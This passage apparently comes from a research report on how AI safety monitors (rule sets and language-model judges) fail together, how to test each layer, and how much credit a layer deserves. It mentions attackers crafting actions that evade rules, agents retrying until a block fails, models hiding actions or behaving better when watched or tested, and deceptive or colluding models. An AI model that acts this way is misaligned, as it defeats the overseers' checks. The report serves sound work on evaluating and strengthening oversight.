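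No adversary adapted to the layers during these tests. An attacker who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them, leaving only the judge to catch it. A result of two equivalent layers on these 560 actions therefore doesn't guarantee two layers of protection against someone who is trying to get past both.

### Weaker separation on unfamiliar actions

The actions came from three collections, all from Yang's own project, which also produced the rules. The smallest collection mainly covers cloud systems and software infrastructure, which the default rules were not written to cover. The rules missed 53% of harmful actions in that collection, compared with about 6% in each of the other two.

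In this collection, pairs that included the rules came to between 1.75 and 2.05 equivalent layers. These values are similar to the earlier ones but closer to the floors, which had risen to between 1.54 and 1.73. Pairs of judges came to between 1.26 and 1.62, and every confidence interval for a pair with the rules overlapped every interval for a pair of judges. The collection has only 87 harmful actions, too few to separate the two kinds of pair.

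Combining the collections may also make the rules look more independent than they are, because the cloud collection supplied 46 of the rules' 75 misses and the three Claude judges did better there than elsewhere. The odds ratio is the odds that a judge misses an action the rules missed, divided by the odds that it misses one they caught, so a ratio of 1 means no association. For Sonnet and the rules, it was 0.72 in the combined data but 1.74 when Yang compared only actions from the same collection. The same comparison gave ratios between 2.1 and 4.0 for the other three judges. None of the four within-collection ratios was statistically significant, but all were above 1, which suggests some coupling.

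Yang also ran the test on 558 pieces of risky Bash code from RedCode-Exec, another team's collection. If review counts as a miss, the rules missed 77% of these and the judges missed between 60% and 73%. On the scale from complete overlap to independence, pairs that included the rules scored 0.43–0.49, about halfway to independence, compared with 0.86–1.10 on the original actions. Pairs of judges still scored lower, at 0.11–0.19.

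### Why "no coupling found" is not independence

A small test can easily fail to detect a real correlation. To show that two layers are close to independent, an evaluator has to use an equivalence test, which rules out any coupling above a limit chosen in advance. Yang required the whole 90% confidence interval of the odds ratio to lie between 0.5 and 2. When review counted as a catch, none of the four pairs that included the rules met this condition. The interval for the rules and GPT-5.5 ran from 0.31 to 10, because GPT-5.5 had only eight misses. When review counted as a miss, the interval for the rules and Sonnet did meet the condition, but the result no longer held after a correction for testing four pairs.

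Yang had also set a second limit, a φ between −0.30 and 0.30. All four pairs with the rules met it, but so did GPT-5.5 and Sonnet, although their odds ratio of 8.5 shows they are clearly coupled. Yang had specified beforehand that such a result would disqualify the limit.

The ceiling on φ explains what went wrong. GPT-5.5 missed 1.4% of the harmful actions and Sonnet missed 17%, so their φ could not have exceeded 0.27 even if Sonnet had missed every action that GPT-5.5 missed. Yang concludes that the tests detected no coupling between the rules and the judges but did not establish independence. An operator who multiplied the two miss rates would be assuming independence, which is consistent with the data but not confirmed by them.

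### What a layer adds to a stack

Suppliers usually report how a safeguard performs alone. What it adds to a stack depends only on the harmful cases that currently leak:

reduction in leak rate = current leak rate × share of current leaks that the new layer catches.

The solo miss rate covers all harmful cases, but the other layers may already catch most of them. To see how misleading this rate can be, Yang took the four possible stacks of three judges and counted the leaks that a further layer would have caught. The four stacks had 98 leaks in total, though the same action could leak from more than one stack. Review counts as a miss in these figures.

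| Added layer | Solo miss rate | Leaks caught, out of 98 |
|---|---|---|
| The remaining judge | 13.3% (average) | 22 |
| Rules | 13.9% | 86 |
| Rules plus a set of cloud rules | 11.1% | 86 |
| A simple list of 50 forbidden patterns | 85.7% | 9 |

The rules were slightly less accurate than the average judge but caught almost four times as many leaks. The list of forbidden patterns missed six out of seven harmful actions, but it still caught a few that three language models had let through.

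The additional cloud rules cut the share of harmful actions that the rules missed on their own by a fifth. They caught 15 more harmful actions in the cloud collection, but all four judges had already caught every one of them, so the combined system caught no additional leaks. For an operator with the same rules and judges, the new rules would have helped only if the judges stopped working.

In the cloud collection, the new rules also reduced the number of equivalent layers, *n*, that the rules formed with each judge, from 1.75–2.05 to 1.56–1.88. The stacks leaked exactly as much as before. The rules had become more accurate without reducing the joint misses, so a larger share of their remaining misses were joint. An operator who saw only the fall in *n* might have concluded that the new rules had made the stacks worse.

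This result comes from a single set of rules and a small number of actions. It shows that a safeguard can score better when tested alone without improving the combined system, but not how often that happens.

### Whether "send to review" is a catch

GPT-5.5 answered "review" for 47 of the 560 harmful actions, far more often than any other layer. Its results depended heavily on whether these answers were counted as catches or misses.

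| Result | Review is a catch | Review is a miss |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5's solo miss rate | 1.4% | 9.8% |
| φ between GPT-5.5 and the other judges | 0.15 to 0.25 | 0.33 or more |
| Equivalent layers for GPT-5.5 and another judge | 1.40 to 1.57 | 1.34 to 1.44 |
| Leaks that GPT-5.5 catches behind the three Claude judges | 21 | 13 |
| Comparisons in which rules and a judge significantly beat two judges | 6 of 12 | 12 of 12 |

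Yang describes these as five reversed conclusions, though some are changes of degree. The practical consequences could still be serious. When "review" counts as a catch, GPT-5.5 looks far more accurate than the other judges, and buying a judge from a second company seems to add some independence. If it counts as a miss instead, GPT-5.5 is barely ahead of Opus, and about half of the apparent advantage of mixing companies disappears.

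Whether a referred harmful action should count as a miss depends on what happens after the referral, and Yang had no data on human reviewers. GPT-5.5 missed 8 harmful actions outright and referred 47. If reviewers wrongly approved 10% of those referrals, GPT-5.5 and the reviewers together would miss about 13 of the 560, or 2.3%. If nobody reviewed the referrals and the agent went ahead anyway, all 55 would be misses. A system that held every referred action forever would stop the 47, but would also hold any harmless actions that the judge referred.

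### A judge that changed during the test

For one of the judges, Yang requested Claude Opus 5, but an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered in 50 of the 112 batches of actions. Fourteen of these batches left some trace of the switch in the transcript, usually a refusal. In the other 36, the only sign was the response field that names the model used. A tester who didn't record that field would have believed that all the answers came from Opus 5.

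The switches were also uneven across the two collections. Opus 4.8 judged 79% of the harmful actions in the cloud collection but 32% of those in the collection used to tune the rules. Any difference in Opus's results between the collections could therefore come from the actions or from the change of model. Yang had planned to keep only the batches from the more common version, but that would have left 279 of the 560 harmful actions, so Yang kept all the batches and reported the change of plan. The main result held for both versions. The φ between Opus and the rules was 0.05 for one and −0.07 for the other.

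Results can differ a great deal between model versions. With review as a catch, Claude Sonnet 5 missed 95 harmful actions, while Sonnet 4.6 missed 21 in a later run in which Yang pinned the version. Results also differed between runs that Yang recorded under the same version name. Sonnet 4.6 raised 76 false alarms on 379 harmless actions in the later run, but only 6 in an earlier one.

The coupling was much more stable than the miss rates. In the run with fixed versions, counting review as a miss, pairs of judges amounted to 1.20 to 1.37 equivalent layers, and pairs that included the rules amounted to 1.88 to 2.18. An evaluator could perhaps reuse a rough estimate of coupling for the next version, but would have to measure the miss rates again.

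### Judges from different companies

In Yang's tests, taking the second judge from another company did little to reduce shared mistakes. A judge from the Chinese company DeepSeek formed between 1.26 and 1.34 equivalent layers with the other judges, counting review as a miss, while two Claude judges formed between 1.22 and 1.32. The DeepSeek judge formed 1.83 equivalent layers with the rules.

Larger studies of other tasks have found similar results. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, while random choices would have matched a third of the time. Models from the same company agreed more often, but accurate models from different companies also agreed with each other. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian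 Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. Random choice is a low baseline, though, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, to people as well as to models.

Two accurate models also agree often simply because both are usually right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, corrected for this with a measure of the form

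(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

where chance agreement is what two independent models with the same accuracy would show. Unlike φ, it counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. (A monitor that can only allow or block has just one way to be wrong about a harmful case, so for such monitors this refinement makes no difference.) Goel and colleagues applied the measure to 130 models and found that the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. Those models are now old, but Yang's results with models from 2026 suggest that the problem hasn't gone away.

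Evidence from forecasting is harder to interpret. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters in earlier research. Part of this correlation is unavoidable, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) describes confident mistakes that GPT-4.1 shared with Claude models, but it covers only 46 questions, and at least one comparison was not statistically significant.

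### Votes and vetoes

Correlated errors are particularly damaging when models vote. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven model families whether one sentence follows from another. The average φ between their errors was 0.39. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into a number of effective votes, where *k* is the number of judges:

effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × average φ).

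For the nine judges this gives 2.2, and adding more similar judges could never raise it above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. The majority vote was right on 72.0% of the questions, and the best single judge on 71.8%. Independent judges of the same quality would have reached about 94% by majority vote. When all nine judges agreed, they were right 91% of the time.

A safety stack normally works by veto, so one layer that recognises the danger is enough to block a request. The same data are more encouraging under this rule. Kohli's nine judges were all wrong at once on 5.1% of the questions, whereas the best single judge was wrong on 28%. In the Colombian study, a vote among 15 models did worse than the best model alone (84% against 91%), but at least one model was right on 98% of the questions. If judges erred on harmful requests as they did on these questions, giving each judge a veto would sharply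 reduce misses despite the coupling, but it would also cause more false alarms.

Voting can also help if the errors are not too strongly correlated. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026), twelve models wrote programs for 224 problems. A vote among three programs achieved 43% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, but less than 30% if all three came from the same model. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, which repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment, reports an average of 387 failures per million inputs for single programs and 131 for majority votes among three.

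### Shared difficulty or a shared flaw

Two judges may miss the same cases because those cases are hard for both, as in Eckhardt and Lee's theory, so correlated misses alone don't show that the judges share a flaw. A shared flaw, which might arise if they learned from the same text, would be dangerous because an attacker who discovered it could defeat both at once.

Yang tried to separate the two explanations. For each pair of judges, Yang scored an action's difficulty by the share of other layers that missed it, then checked how far the pair's joint misses exceeded chance among actions of similar difficulty. When Yang scored difficulty using only the other two judges, it accounted for 54% of the excess joint misses, or 62% if review counts as a miss. When Yang included the rules as well, the figures fell to 32% and 48%, because the rules' misses are a poor indicator of which actions are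 hard for a language model.

Neither measure of difficulty settles the question. A score based on two or three layers is crude, so it will not account for some real differences in difficulty. But if all four judges share a flaw, the actions that trigger it will also defeat the judges used to measure difficulty, and the calculation will count the flaw as difficulty.

Kohli measured question difficulty by human disagreement and found that difficulty accounted for only 6.8% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges. This doesn't contradict Yang, because a question that people find easy can still mislead language models. Alotaibi and Ahmed found no pair of safeguards whose failures were clearly more correlated than those of two runs of the same attack on an unprotected model.

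Yang also tested whether judges fail together because disguised commands fool several of them at once. The judges were less likely to jointly miss disguised commands than other harmful actions. But the test of encoded and indirect commands had at most three joint misses per pair of judges, so it can rule out only a strong effect.

Different failures don't prove different causes either. When Nogueira and colleagues read the faulty programs, they found that those failing on different tests often contained the same underlying mistake.

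According to Ghanem, two models may share training data, an ancestor model, training methods, or the tools and instructions around them. This suggests why changing the supplier achieves so little, since a different supplier mainly changes the training methods, while much of the public training text stays the same. Rules and a language model check actions differently, but both may apply the same mistaken idea of what is harmful.

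### Shared failures among alignment techniques

Shared failures also matter for the techniques developers use to make the model itself safe. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, warn that combining such techniques adds no protection if their failures coincide perfectly. Researchers can't measure this overlap by running hundreds of test cases, because many of the feared failures involve future systems, so Dung and Mai compared seven techniques by argument, asking which of seven conditions could make each one fail.

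Three techniques that fit easily into current training methods turned out to share almost all their weaknesses. One trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, another on an AI's ratings, and the third has a weaker supervisor train a stronger model. Dung and Mai judge that all three could fail if

- AI abilities grow very far or in sudden jumps;
- models learn early on to pretend that they share human goals;
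- training on a narrow task makes a model misbehave more widely;
- checking an answer is not much easier than producing it;
- a model behaves well in training but differently elsewhere.

Other techniques complement each other better. In debate, two AI systems argue before a human judge. This could expose a model that is only pretending to behave well, but it fails if the two systems collude. Representation engineering changes a model's internal activity directly, without relying on a contest between two systems, but a model that learned early to deceive might fool it. Dung and Mai suggest combining the two techniques, although both could still fail if good behaviour in training doesn't carry over to new situations.

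They call their analysis exploratory, and some entries are debatable. In their table, they mark iterated amplification, in which a person splits hard tasks among weaker AI systems, as prone to neither deception nor collusion, but in the text they write that it may be prone to both. Two techniques that share a weakness also don't always fail together. Suppose a dangerous condition arises 10% of the time, and each of two techniques then fails half the time, independently of the other. Overall, each fails 5% of the time, and both fail together 2.5% of the time. That is ten times the 0.25% that multiplying the two rates would give, but half the risk of relying on one technique.

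Techniques that train or adjust a single model all contribute to one layer, the model's own behaviour. Dung and Mai left monitoring out of their comparison but consider it a promising addition because it works so differently from those techniques.

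## Ways to test each layer separately

A tester has to change the test to find out what a layer would do with cases that another layer normally stops, and can do so in six ways.

| Method | What it estimates |
|---|---|
| Remove the monitor | Model failure rate |
| Run the monitor on a model trained without refusals | Monitor's miss rate on that model's failures |
| Replay recorded outputs | Monitor's miss rate on the recorded failures |
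| Insert known harmful cases | Layer's solo miss rate on those cases |
| Run the monitor in record-only mode | Model failure rate, in-stack miss rate and false alarms |
| Continue halted runs in a sandbox or simulation | Share of halted runs that would have ended in harm |

### Removing the monitor

The tester runs the same requests with and without the monitor. The run without it gives the model failure rate, which the tester can use to calculate the in-stack miss rate. Government institutes do something similar when developers switch off their classifiers for a test. Terrosi and colleagues compared their simulated car with and without its monitor. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2025) describes similar driving simulations that also show which of the monitor's interventions were unnecessary.

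The two runs can also differ for other reasons. A language model may refuse a request once and comply the next time, so the tester should repeat each request. Removing the monitor may also change what the model receives, for example if the monitor adds a warning to suspicious requests. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022) uses a "null" monitor, which never raises an alarm, to measure performance without a monitor. A tester can do the same by fixing the monitor's verdict at "allow" and leaving the rest of its software in place. If the model can delete files or send emails, the tester has to run it in a sandbox, an isolated environment where its actions have no outside effects.

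### Running the monitor on a model without refusals

A cautious model produces few failures to test the monitor on. A developer can get more by putting the monitor behind a version of the model that was never trained to refuse. If the normal model fails on 20 of 1,000 requests and this version fails on 800, the developer can test the monitor on 40 times as many failures. Outside testers can use an "uncensored" open model, which has been modified to comply with almost any request.

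*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) presents a benchmark for filters and monitors. An uncensored Mistral model wrote all the responses and 380 of the harmful requests. In the first evaluation, a small Mistral model used as a monitor detected about 97% of harmful cases, far more than any competitor. Waibl and colleagues suspected that it was picking up statistical traces of the other Mistral model's text. After another model paraphrased the 380 requests, the Mistral monitor's score fell to 94%, while the other monitors' scores barely changed.

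A tester should therefore avoid taking the monitor and the refusal-free model from the same family. Paraphrasing helps but can introduce errors. When Waibl and colleagues had the harmful responses paraphrased, some of the original hedges were lost, which may have made the responses easier to recognise.

### Replaying recorded outputs

The tester saves the model's responses and gives them to the monitor later, which lets them compare several monitors, or several thresholds for one monitor, on the same failures. If the saved responses come from the current model and include the failures that the live monitor blocked, the result estimates the in-stack miss rate.

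Incomplete recordings can be misleading. Suppose an operator has kept only the leaks and uses them to compare its current monitor with a new one. The current monitor missed all of these cases by definition, so its miss rate is 100% and almost any other monitor will look better.

A replay may also give the monitor more time than it has in service. Suppose a monitor misses 10% of failures when it can finish its work, but the stack lets a response through if no verdict arrives within a second. If 5% of verdicts arrive late, regardless of the case, the miss rate in service is 5% + 0.95 × 10% = 14.5%. Waibl and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 took 1.12 seconds to judge a response, so a monitor based on it could easily exceed such a limit. Tests on recordings have also been too optimistic in driving research. Ferreira and colleagues cite a study in which simulated drives revealed safety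 violations that offline tests had missed.

### Inserting known harmful cases

A tester can send known harmful cases to a single layer and count how many it lets through. This measures the layer's own miss rate on those cases and quickly shows whether it has stopped working. The cases must go straight to that layer, because an earlier one may otherwise stop them.

The tester should include harmless cases too, because a monitor that blocks 30% of everything at random will also catch 30% of the harmful cases. In *Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning*, Ferreira, Arlat and colleagues (2021) tried three monitors on 79 datasets and found them no more accurate than a random one.

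Like seeded faults in software, the inserted cases may not resemble real failures. According to Waibl and colleagues, published benchmarks that test whether a model refuses, such as HarmBench, also typically use prompts that an attacker has optimised against a particular model. A filter's score on these prompts therefore depends partly on which model the attacker targeted.

### Record-only mode

In record-only mode, the monitor logs its verdict on every case but blocks nothing, so a single run fills in all four cells for the model and the monitor. Operators would normally do this in a test environment because nothing stops the harmful cases. On live traffic, the operator can try out a new monitor this way while the existing one continues to block. But if the new monitor receives only the cases the existing one let through, the log shows what it would add to the existing layers, not how well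 it works alone.

The operator also has to find out which cases were harmful. This is often unknown at the time, so evaluators of autonomous systems must record all the sensor data and label it later, according to the 2025 survey by Ferreira and colleagues. They also need to repeat the evaluation periodically, because the inputs change.

Record-only mode can't show how an agent or user would respond to a block. Suppose a monitor misses 10% of an agent's harmful actions, and the agent tries something else whenever it is blocked, up to five attempts in all. If each attempt independently has a 10% chance of success, the agent succeeds in 1 − 0.9⁵ = 41% of runs. In record-only mode, the first attempt always goes through, so the agent has no reason to try again, and the logged miss rate is only 10%.

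### Test points between the layers

Most of these methods require access to the point between two layers. Water engineers build such access into backflow preventers, which stop contaminated water from flowing back into the drinking-water supply. One common type has two check valves in series, with a shutoff valve at each end. As with the valves in nuclear plants, one check valve can fail unnoticed while the other holds.

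The device therefore has small taps, called test cocks, which let a tester measure the pressure on both sides of each check valve. The tester stops the flow and checks one valve at a time. Under the State of Tennessee's *Double Check Valve Assembly Test Procedure*, the second valve passes if the gauge holds steady at 1 psi or more. If the pressure drops below that, the valve needs repair, even if the first one works. Testers following the American Water Works Association's manual (2015) also record "tight" or "leaked" for each valve.

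The Space Shuttle's booster joint had no test point between the primary O-ring and the putty, so the putty could hide a bad ring.

The software equivalent is to log what passes through every interface. For each case, the operator would save

- the request as the user sent it and as the model received it;
- the model's complete response before a monitor changed or withheld it;
- every layer's score, threshold and verdict;
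- the version of each component that actually ran;
- the final outcome.

The operator also needs a way to insert test cases in front of each layer. The logs are dangerous because they contain the malware and instructions that the stack kept from users. Waibl and colleagues restrict access to all their datasets and consider the collection of harmful responses the most sensitive.

### Continuing halted runs

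When a monitor halts an agent, nobody sees what the agent would have done next. Waymo had this problem with its self-driving cars, because a trained operator sat behind the wheel and could take over at any time. Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, describe how the company used simulation to estimate what would have happened without the takeover:

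1. Waymo gave the driving software the car's position and speed at the takeover, along with the recorded sensor data, and simulated where it would have driven over the next few seconds.
2. It checked whether the car's simulated path overlapped with the recorded path of anyone else.
3. If so, it simulated how the other person would have braked or swerved in response to the car.
4. If the two still made contact, it estimated how severe the collision would have been.

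Waymo used the version of the software that had been driving at the time. A newer version would have given misleading results, because the company had used these same takeovers to improve it.

The data cover 6.1 million miles with an operator in 2019, and 65,000 miles without one between January 2019 and September 2020, all in the Phoenix area. There were 20 actual contacts, including very minor ones, and the simulations added 27 that the operators had apparently prevented. Two of the actual contacts would have been worse in simulation without the takeover, so Schwall and colleagues count them as simulated, which gives 18 actual and 29 simulated. They would not expect any of the 47 to cause severe injuries.

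The road record alone would have left out more than half of these contacts. Counting every takeover as a prevented crash would have been a much larger error, because most takeovers had nothing to do with safety and over 99.9% led to no contact in the simulation.

These counts also give a rough miss rate for the operators. Of the 20 actual contacts, 19 happened in cars with an operator. Operators prevented another 27, so they missed 19 of 46, or about 41%. But in most of those 19, another car ran into the back of the Waymo vehicle, which its operator could do little about.

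The simulated contacts are uncertain because they depend on how other people would have reacted. Waymo's model predicted a single reaction in each situation, although real drivers vary. In a simulated head-on collision, Waymo assumed that the wrong-way driver was too impaired or tired to swerve. Schwall and colleagues acknowledge that some of the simulated collisions might not have happened. But some takeovers that looked unnecessary may have prevented a crash with a distracted driver.

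According to *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), Waymo also checked its simulator against closed-course tests to confirm, for example, that the simulated car braked like the real one. The company did not consider simulation or real driving sufficient on its own.

An AI operator can save an agent's state when the monitor halts it and continue the run in a sandbox. It should do this several times for each halted run, because the agent may act differently each time. The earlier log, with 20 harmful runs, 180 halted runs and 800 harmless ones, fits both system A and system B. If 60% of the continuations end in harm, about 108 of the halted runs would have been harmful. The model failure rate is then 128 in 1,000, or 12.8%, and the monitor missed 20 of 128 failures, or about 16%.

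To check the sandbox, the operator can also save the state of some runs that nobody halted, continue them from that state in the sandbox, and compare the results with what really happened. The estimate will still be wrong if, for example, the sandbox gives unrealistic replies to the agent's emails, or the agent notices that it is in a sandbox and behaves better.

### Turning both layers on and off

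A tester who can switch off either layer can run all four combinations on the same requests. Researchers call each combination an arm. The invented figures below show the share of cases that end in harm. "Refusals off" means a version of the model that was not trained to refuse.

| | Monitor off | Monitor on | Share of failures the monitor misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Refusals off** | 80% | 8% | 10% |
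| **Refusals on** | 20% | 5% | 25% |

If the tester had measured the monitor only on the refusal-free model, they would have predicted a leak rate of 20% × 10% = 2% for the full stack, but the actual rate is 5%.

Together, the layers reduce harm by 75 percentage points, but the monitor's share depends on which layer is counted first. If the monitor is counted first, it reduces harm from 80% to 8%, or 72 points, which leaves 3 for the refusals. If the refusals are counted first, they contribute 60 points and the monitor only 15.

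The order would matter even if the layers failed independently, because the monitor can't prevent harm that the refusals have already prevented. With a constant miss rate of 10%, the monitor would contribute 72 points if counted first and 18 if counted second. Most of the gap between 72 and 15 therefore comes from the order, and the sign of coupling is the increase in the miss rate from 10% to 25%.

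One way to avoid choosing an order is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing a joint gain among partners. It averages each layer's contribution over all possible orders:

monitor: (72 + 15) / 2 = 43.5 points

refusals: (60 + 3) / 2 = 31.5 points

The two values add up to the full 75-point reduction, and they don't depend on which layer is added first. But neither value matches the effect of a decision the operator can make. Removing the monitor from the current stack would increase harm by 15 points, not 43.5, and removing the refusals would increase it by 3 points, not 31.5.

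The Shapley values also depend on a system that the operator may never intend to use. If the model with neither layer had caused harm in 50% of cases instead of 80%, and the other three results were the same, the monitor's Shapley value would be 28.5 instead of 43.5, although the deployed stack would be identical. For most decisions, the four original percentages are more useful than the Shapley values.

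The number of arms doubles with each additional layer, so seven layers that can each be on or off require 128 arms. Record-only mode can make some of these arms unnecessary. The tester runs both versions of the model while the monitor records its verdicts without blocking anything, then uses those verdicts to calculate what would have happened with the monitor on. This works only if nobody would react to a block.

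### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

The four arms show how much harm a monitor prevents but not how much it interferes with useful work. Guerin and colleagues propose three measures that cover both. They score each outcome for safety and for how well the system performs its task, which they call its mission. Averaged over the test cases,

- safety gain = safety with the monitor − safety without it;
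- residual hazard = safety with a perfect model − safety with the monitor;
- availability cost = mission performance without the monitor − mission performance with it.

Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the hazard of the model alone. If every harmful outcome counts equally, the monitor in the four-arm example has a safety gain of 15 points and a residual hazard of 5 with the refusals on. With the refusals off, the figures are 72 and 8. Guerin and colleagues stress that such results apply only to the model and conditions tested.

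The results also depend on whether the tester counts wrong predictions or accidents. Guerin and colleagues simulated 53 drives in which a pedestrian suddenly stepped in front of a car. The monitor stopped the car if the camera image seemed faulty or the object detector's results were implausible.

| What the tester scores | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors by the object detector | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
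| Accidents and driving time | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

The monitor looked good as an error detector because it removed about three quarters of the hazard with little downside. But it prevented only half of the accidents, and the car lost 80% of its driving time because the first alarm ended the drive. Monitors for AI agents can have the same problem if the first alarm ends the run. A monitor that raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless actions, independently each time, will halt 87% of harmless 200-action runs.

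In another experiment, a monitor checked possible emergency landing sites for a drone. It removed about 80% of the hazard when scored on individual sites, but about a third when scored on where the drone would actually land. If the monitor rejected the only safe site, the drone opened a parachute wherever it was, so a false alarm could be dangerous. The rule that a layer can't increase harm if it only blocks therefore assumes that blocking is safe, which may not be true of halting an agent halfway through moving a database.

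Later studies have adopted these measures. For example, *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) uses them for a monitor of a car's perception system, and *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) applies them to a system that helps aircraft find the runway. The runway system's model made errors on about 20% of images. Three monitors in sequence caught about half of the sources of error, with an availability cost of about 0.3.

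### Benchmarks of stand-alone monitors

An operator choosing a monitor can start with published benchmarks, which test monitors without the operator's own model. *BELLS* (Dorn and Variengien, 2024) presented an early benchmark for safeguards that read a model's inputs and outputs, which Dorn and Variengien described as "independent from the model". They were mainly concerned that safeguards become less effective as new kinds of failure appear, so they wanted to test safeguards on types of failure that emerged after the safeguards were trained.

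*The bitter lesson of misuse detection* (2025) reports that, on the benchmark, general-purpose language models with a very simple prompt consistently outperformed five commercial products, none of which was good enough for high-stakes use. The paper recommends building monitors on strong general models.

BELLS-O, the 2026 successor, has more mixed results. Waibl and colleagues tested 33 systems from 17 developers and measured speed and cost. The table shows a leading specialised system for each task and, where possible, a strong general model.

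| Task | Specialised system: harmful cases detected / false alarms | General model: harmful cases detected / false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | Qwen3Guard: 94.9% / 0.0% | gpt-oss-120b: 93.5% / 0.3% |
| Harmful responses | Qwen3Guard: 95.8% / 0.0% | GPT-5.2: 95.4% / 0.0% |
| Jailbreaks | Lakera Guard: 95.3% / 81.9% | GPT-5.2: 90.5% / 15.9% |
| Prompt injections (instructions hidden in a model's input) | PIGuard: 92.1% / 0.3% | none above 69.2% detected |

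On ordinary harmful requests and responses, the best specialised systems were as accurate as the best general models, and specialised systems were typically about five times as fast. General models were better at detecting jailbreaks, because the specialised detectors often reacted to the disguise instead of the request. For example, Lakera Guard flagged most of the harmless requests that Waibl and colleagues had disguised in the same ways. The general models did poorly on prompt injections, but they were prompted to look for harm with no mention of injections, so a better prompt might narrow the gap.

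Newer general models usually raised fewer false alarms but didn't catch more jailbreaks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 14.4% of the harmless requests, compared with 25.6% for Sonnet 4.5, while both detected about 77% of the harmful ones. When attacks used text drawn as pictures made of keyboard characters, 17 of 19 systems detected less than half of them.

These figures are solo miss rates on selected cases. Waibl and colleagues left borderline content out of their collection of requests and didn't test agents, long conversations or real traffic. They also couldn't include monitors that companies such as Anthropic use only around their own models. An operator can attach the same safeguard to almost any model, as Dorn and Variengien point out, but its miss rate may change when the model does. The benchmarks are useful for ruling out monitors that are slow, expensive or prone to false alarms, but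 the operator still has to test the remaining ones with its own model.

### When a layer behaves differently alone

Testing each layer separately can change the behaviour it is supposed to measure. A model may act more cautiously, or hide its actions better, if it knows that a monitor is watching. A model without refusals may also fail in different ways from the one the operator uses. A separate test therefore can't replace a joint one, but a tester can use both to find out how much the behaviour changes.

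To measure how the model reacts to oversight, the tester varies what the model is told separately from what the monitor does. In two of four arms, the tester tells the model that a monitor is watching. In both the informed pair and the uninformed pair, the monitor blocks in one arm and only records in the other.

Suppose the recording arms give these results:

| | Model failure rate | Monitor's miss rate | Expected leak rate |
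|---|---|---|---|
| **Model not told** | 20% | 25% | 5.0% |
| **Model told** | 12% | 40% | 4.8% |

The warning prevents many failures, but the monitor misses a larger share of those that remain, so a joint test would show almost no difference with or without the warning. The warning would also keep preventing failures if the monitor broke, as long as the model didn't find out, so that benefit isn't evidence that the monitor works. If more failures get through when the monitor blocks actions than you would expect from the arms where it only records them, the model is probably getting around blocks by trying again.

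This design fails if the model recognises the whole experiment as a test, because it may then behave well in all four arms but differently once deployed.

The tester can check a refusal-free model by comparing its responses with the normal model's on the same requests. In the earlier four-arm example, the refusal-free model fails on 800 of 1,000 requests and the normal model fails on 200. Suppose the refusal-free model also fails on all of those 200 requests. The monitor misses 25% of the normal model's failures, and the tester compares that with the share of the refusal-free model's responses to the same 200 requests that the monitor misses.

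A monitor might miss 25% of the normal model's failures but only 10% of a refusal-free model's failures. To find out why, the tester can give the refusal-free model 200 requests on which the normal model failed and run the monitor on its responses. If the monitor misses 50 of them, also 25%, the overall rate of 10% was lower because the refusal-free model also fails on many requests that are easier for the monitor. The tester can then use the refusal-free model to generate more failures, provided that the requests are of the kind on which the normal model fails. If the monitor misses only 20, or 10%, the normal model's responses must be harder to recognise, and the refusal-free model is a poor substitute.

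The comparison is less precise for a very cautious model because it produces few failures. With 20 failures, the tester could probably tell a miss rate of 10% from 50%, but not from 15%.

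## How much credit a layer may be given

Whoever measures a layer must still decide how far to rely on it. A developer can give the reasons for that decision in a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A layer's credit is the reduction in risk that the argument attributes to it.

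A monitor that misses 10% of the model's failures cuts the harm to a tenth, so its credit is ten. In the earlier example with easy and hard cases, the monitor missed 10% of cases when tested alone but 32.5% of the model's failures, so its credit is only about three.

### The rules in the process industries

Chemical engineers use layer-of-protection analysis (LOPA) to decide how much credit to give a safeguard. They consider one cause of an accident at a time, such as a failed controller, which they call the initiating event. They estimate how often it occurs, multiply that frequency by each layer's probability of failing when needed, and compare the result with the risk their company tolerates.

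A safeguard has to meet three conditions to count. According to AIChE's *LOPA*, an article from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, it must be

- effective, so that it actually prevents the accident in question when it works as designed;
- independent of the initiating event and of the components of other layers;
- auditable, so that someone can check that it works.

The safety consultancy Primatech adds that the same safeguard may qualify in one scenario and not in another, and that mistakes are common. *Auditing IPLs Using Safety Critical Functions Manuals* (2014) reports that engineers normally confirm effectiveness and independence during the analysis, but often ignore the third condition, auditability, until someone has to do an audit.

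In an example from GE Vernova's *Safeguards and IPLs*, a controller monitors the liquid level in a high-pressure tank. It closes a valve if the level falls too far, because gas could then escape and burst the equipment downstream. If the controller fails, a low-level alarm can warn the operators. The alarm counts as a layer because it has its own hardware and its own connections to the tank.

### One calculation, with and without independence

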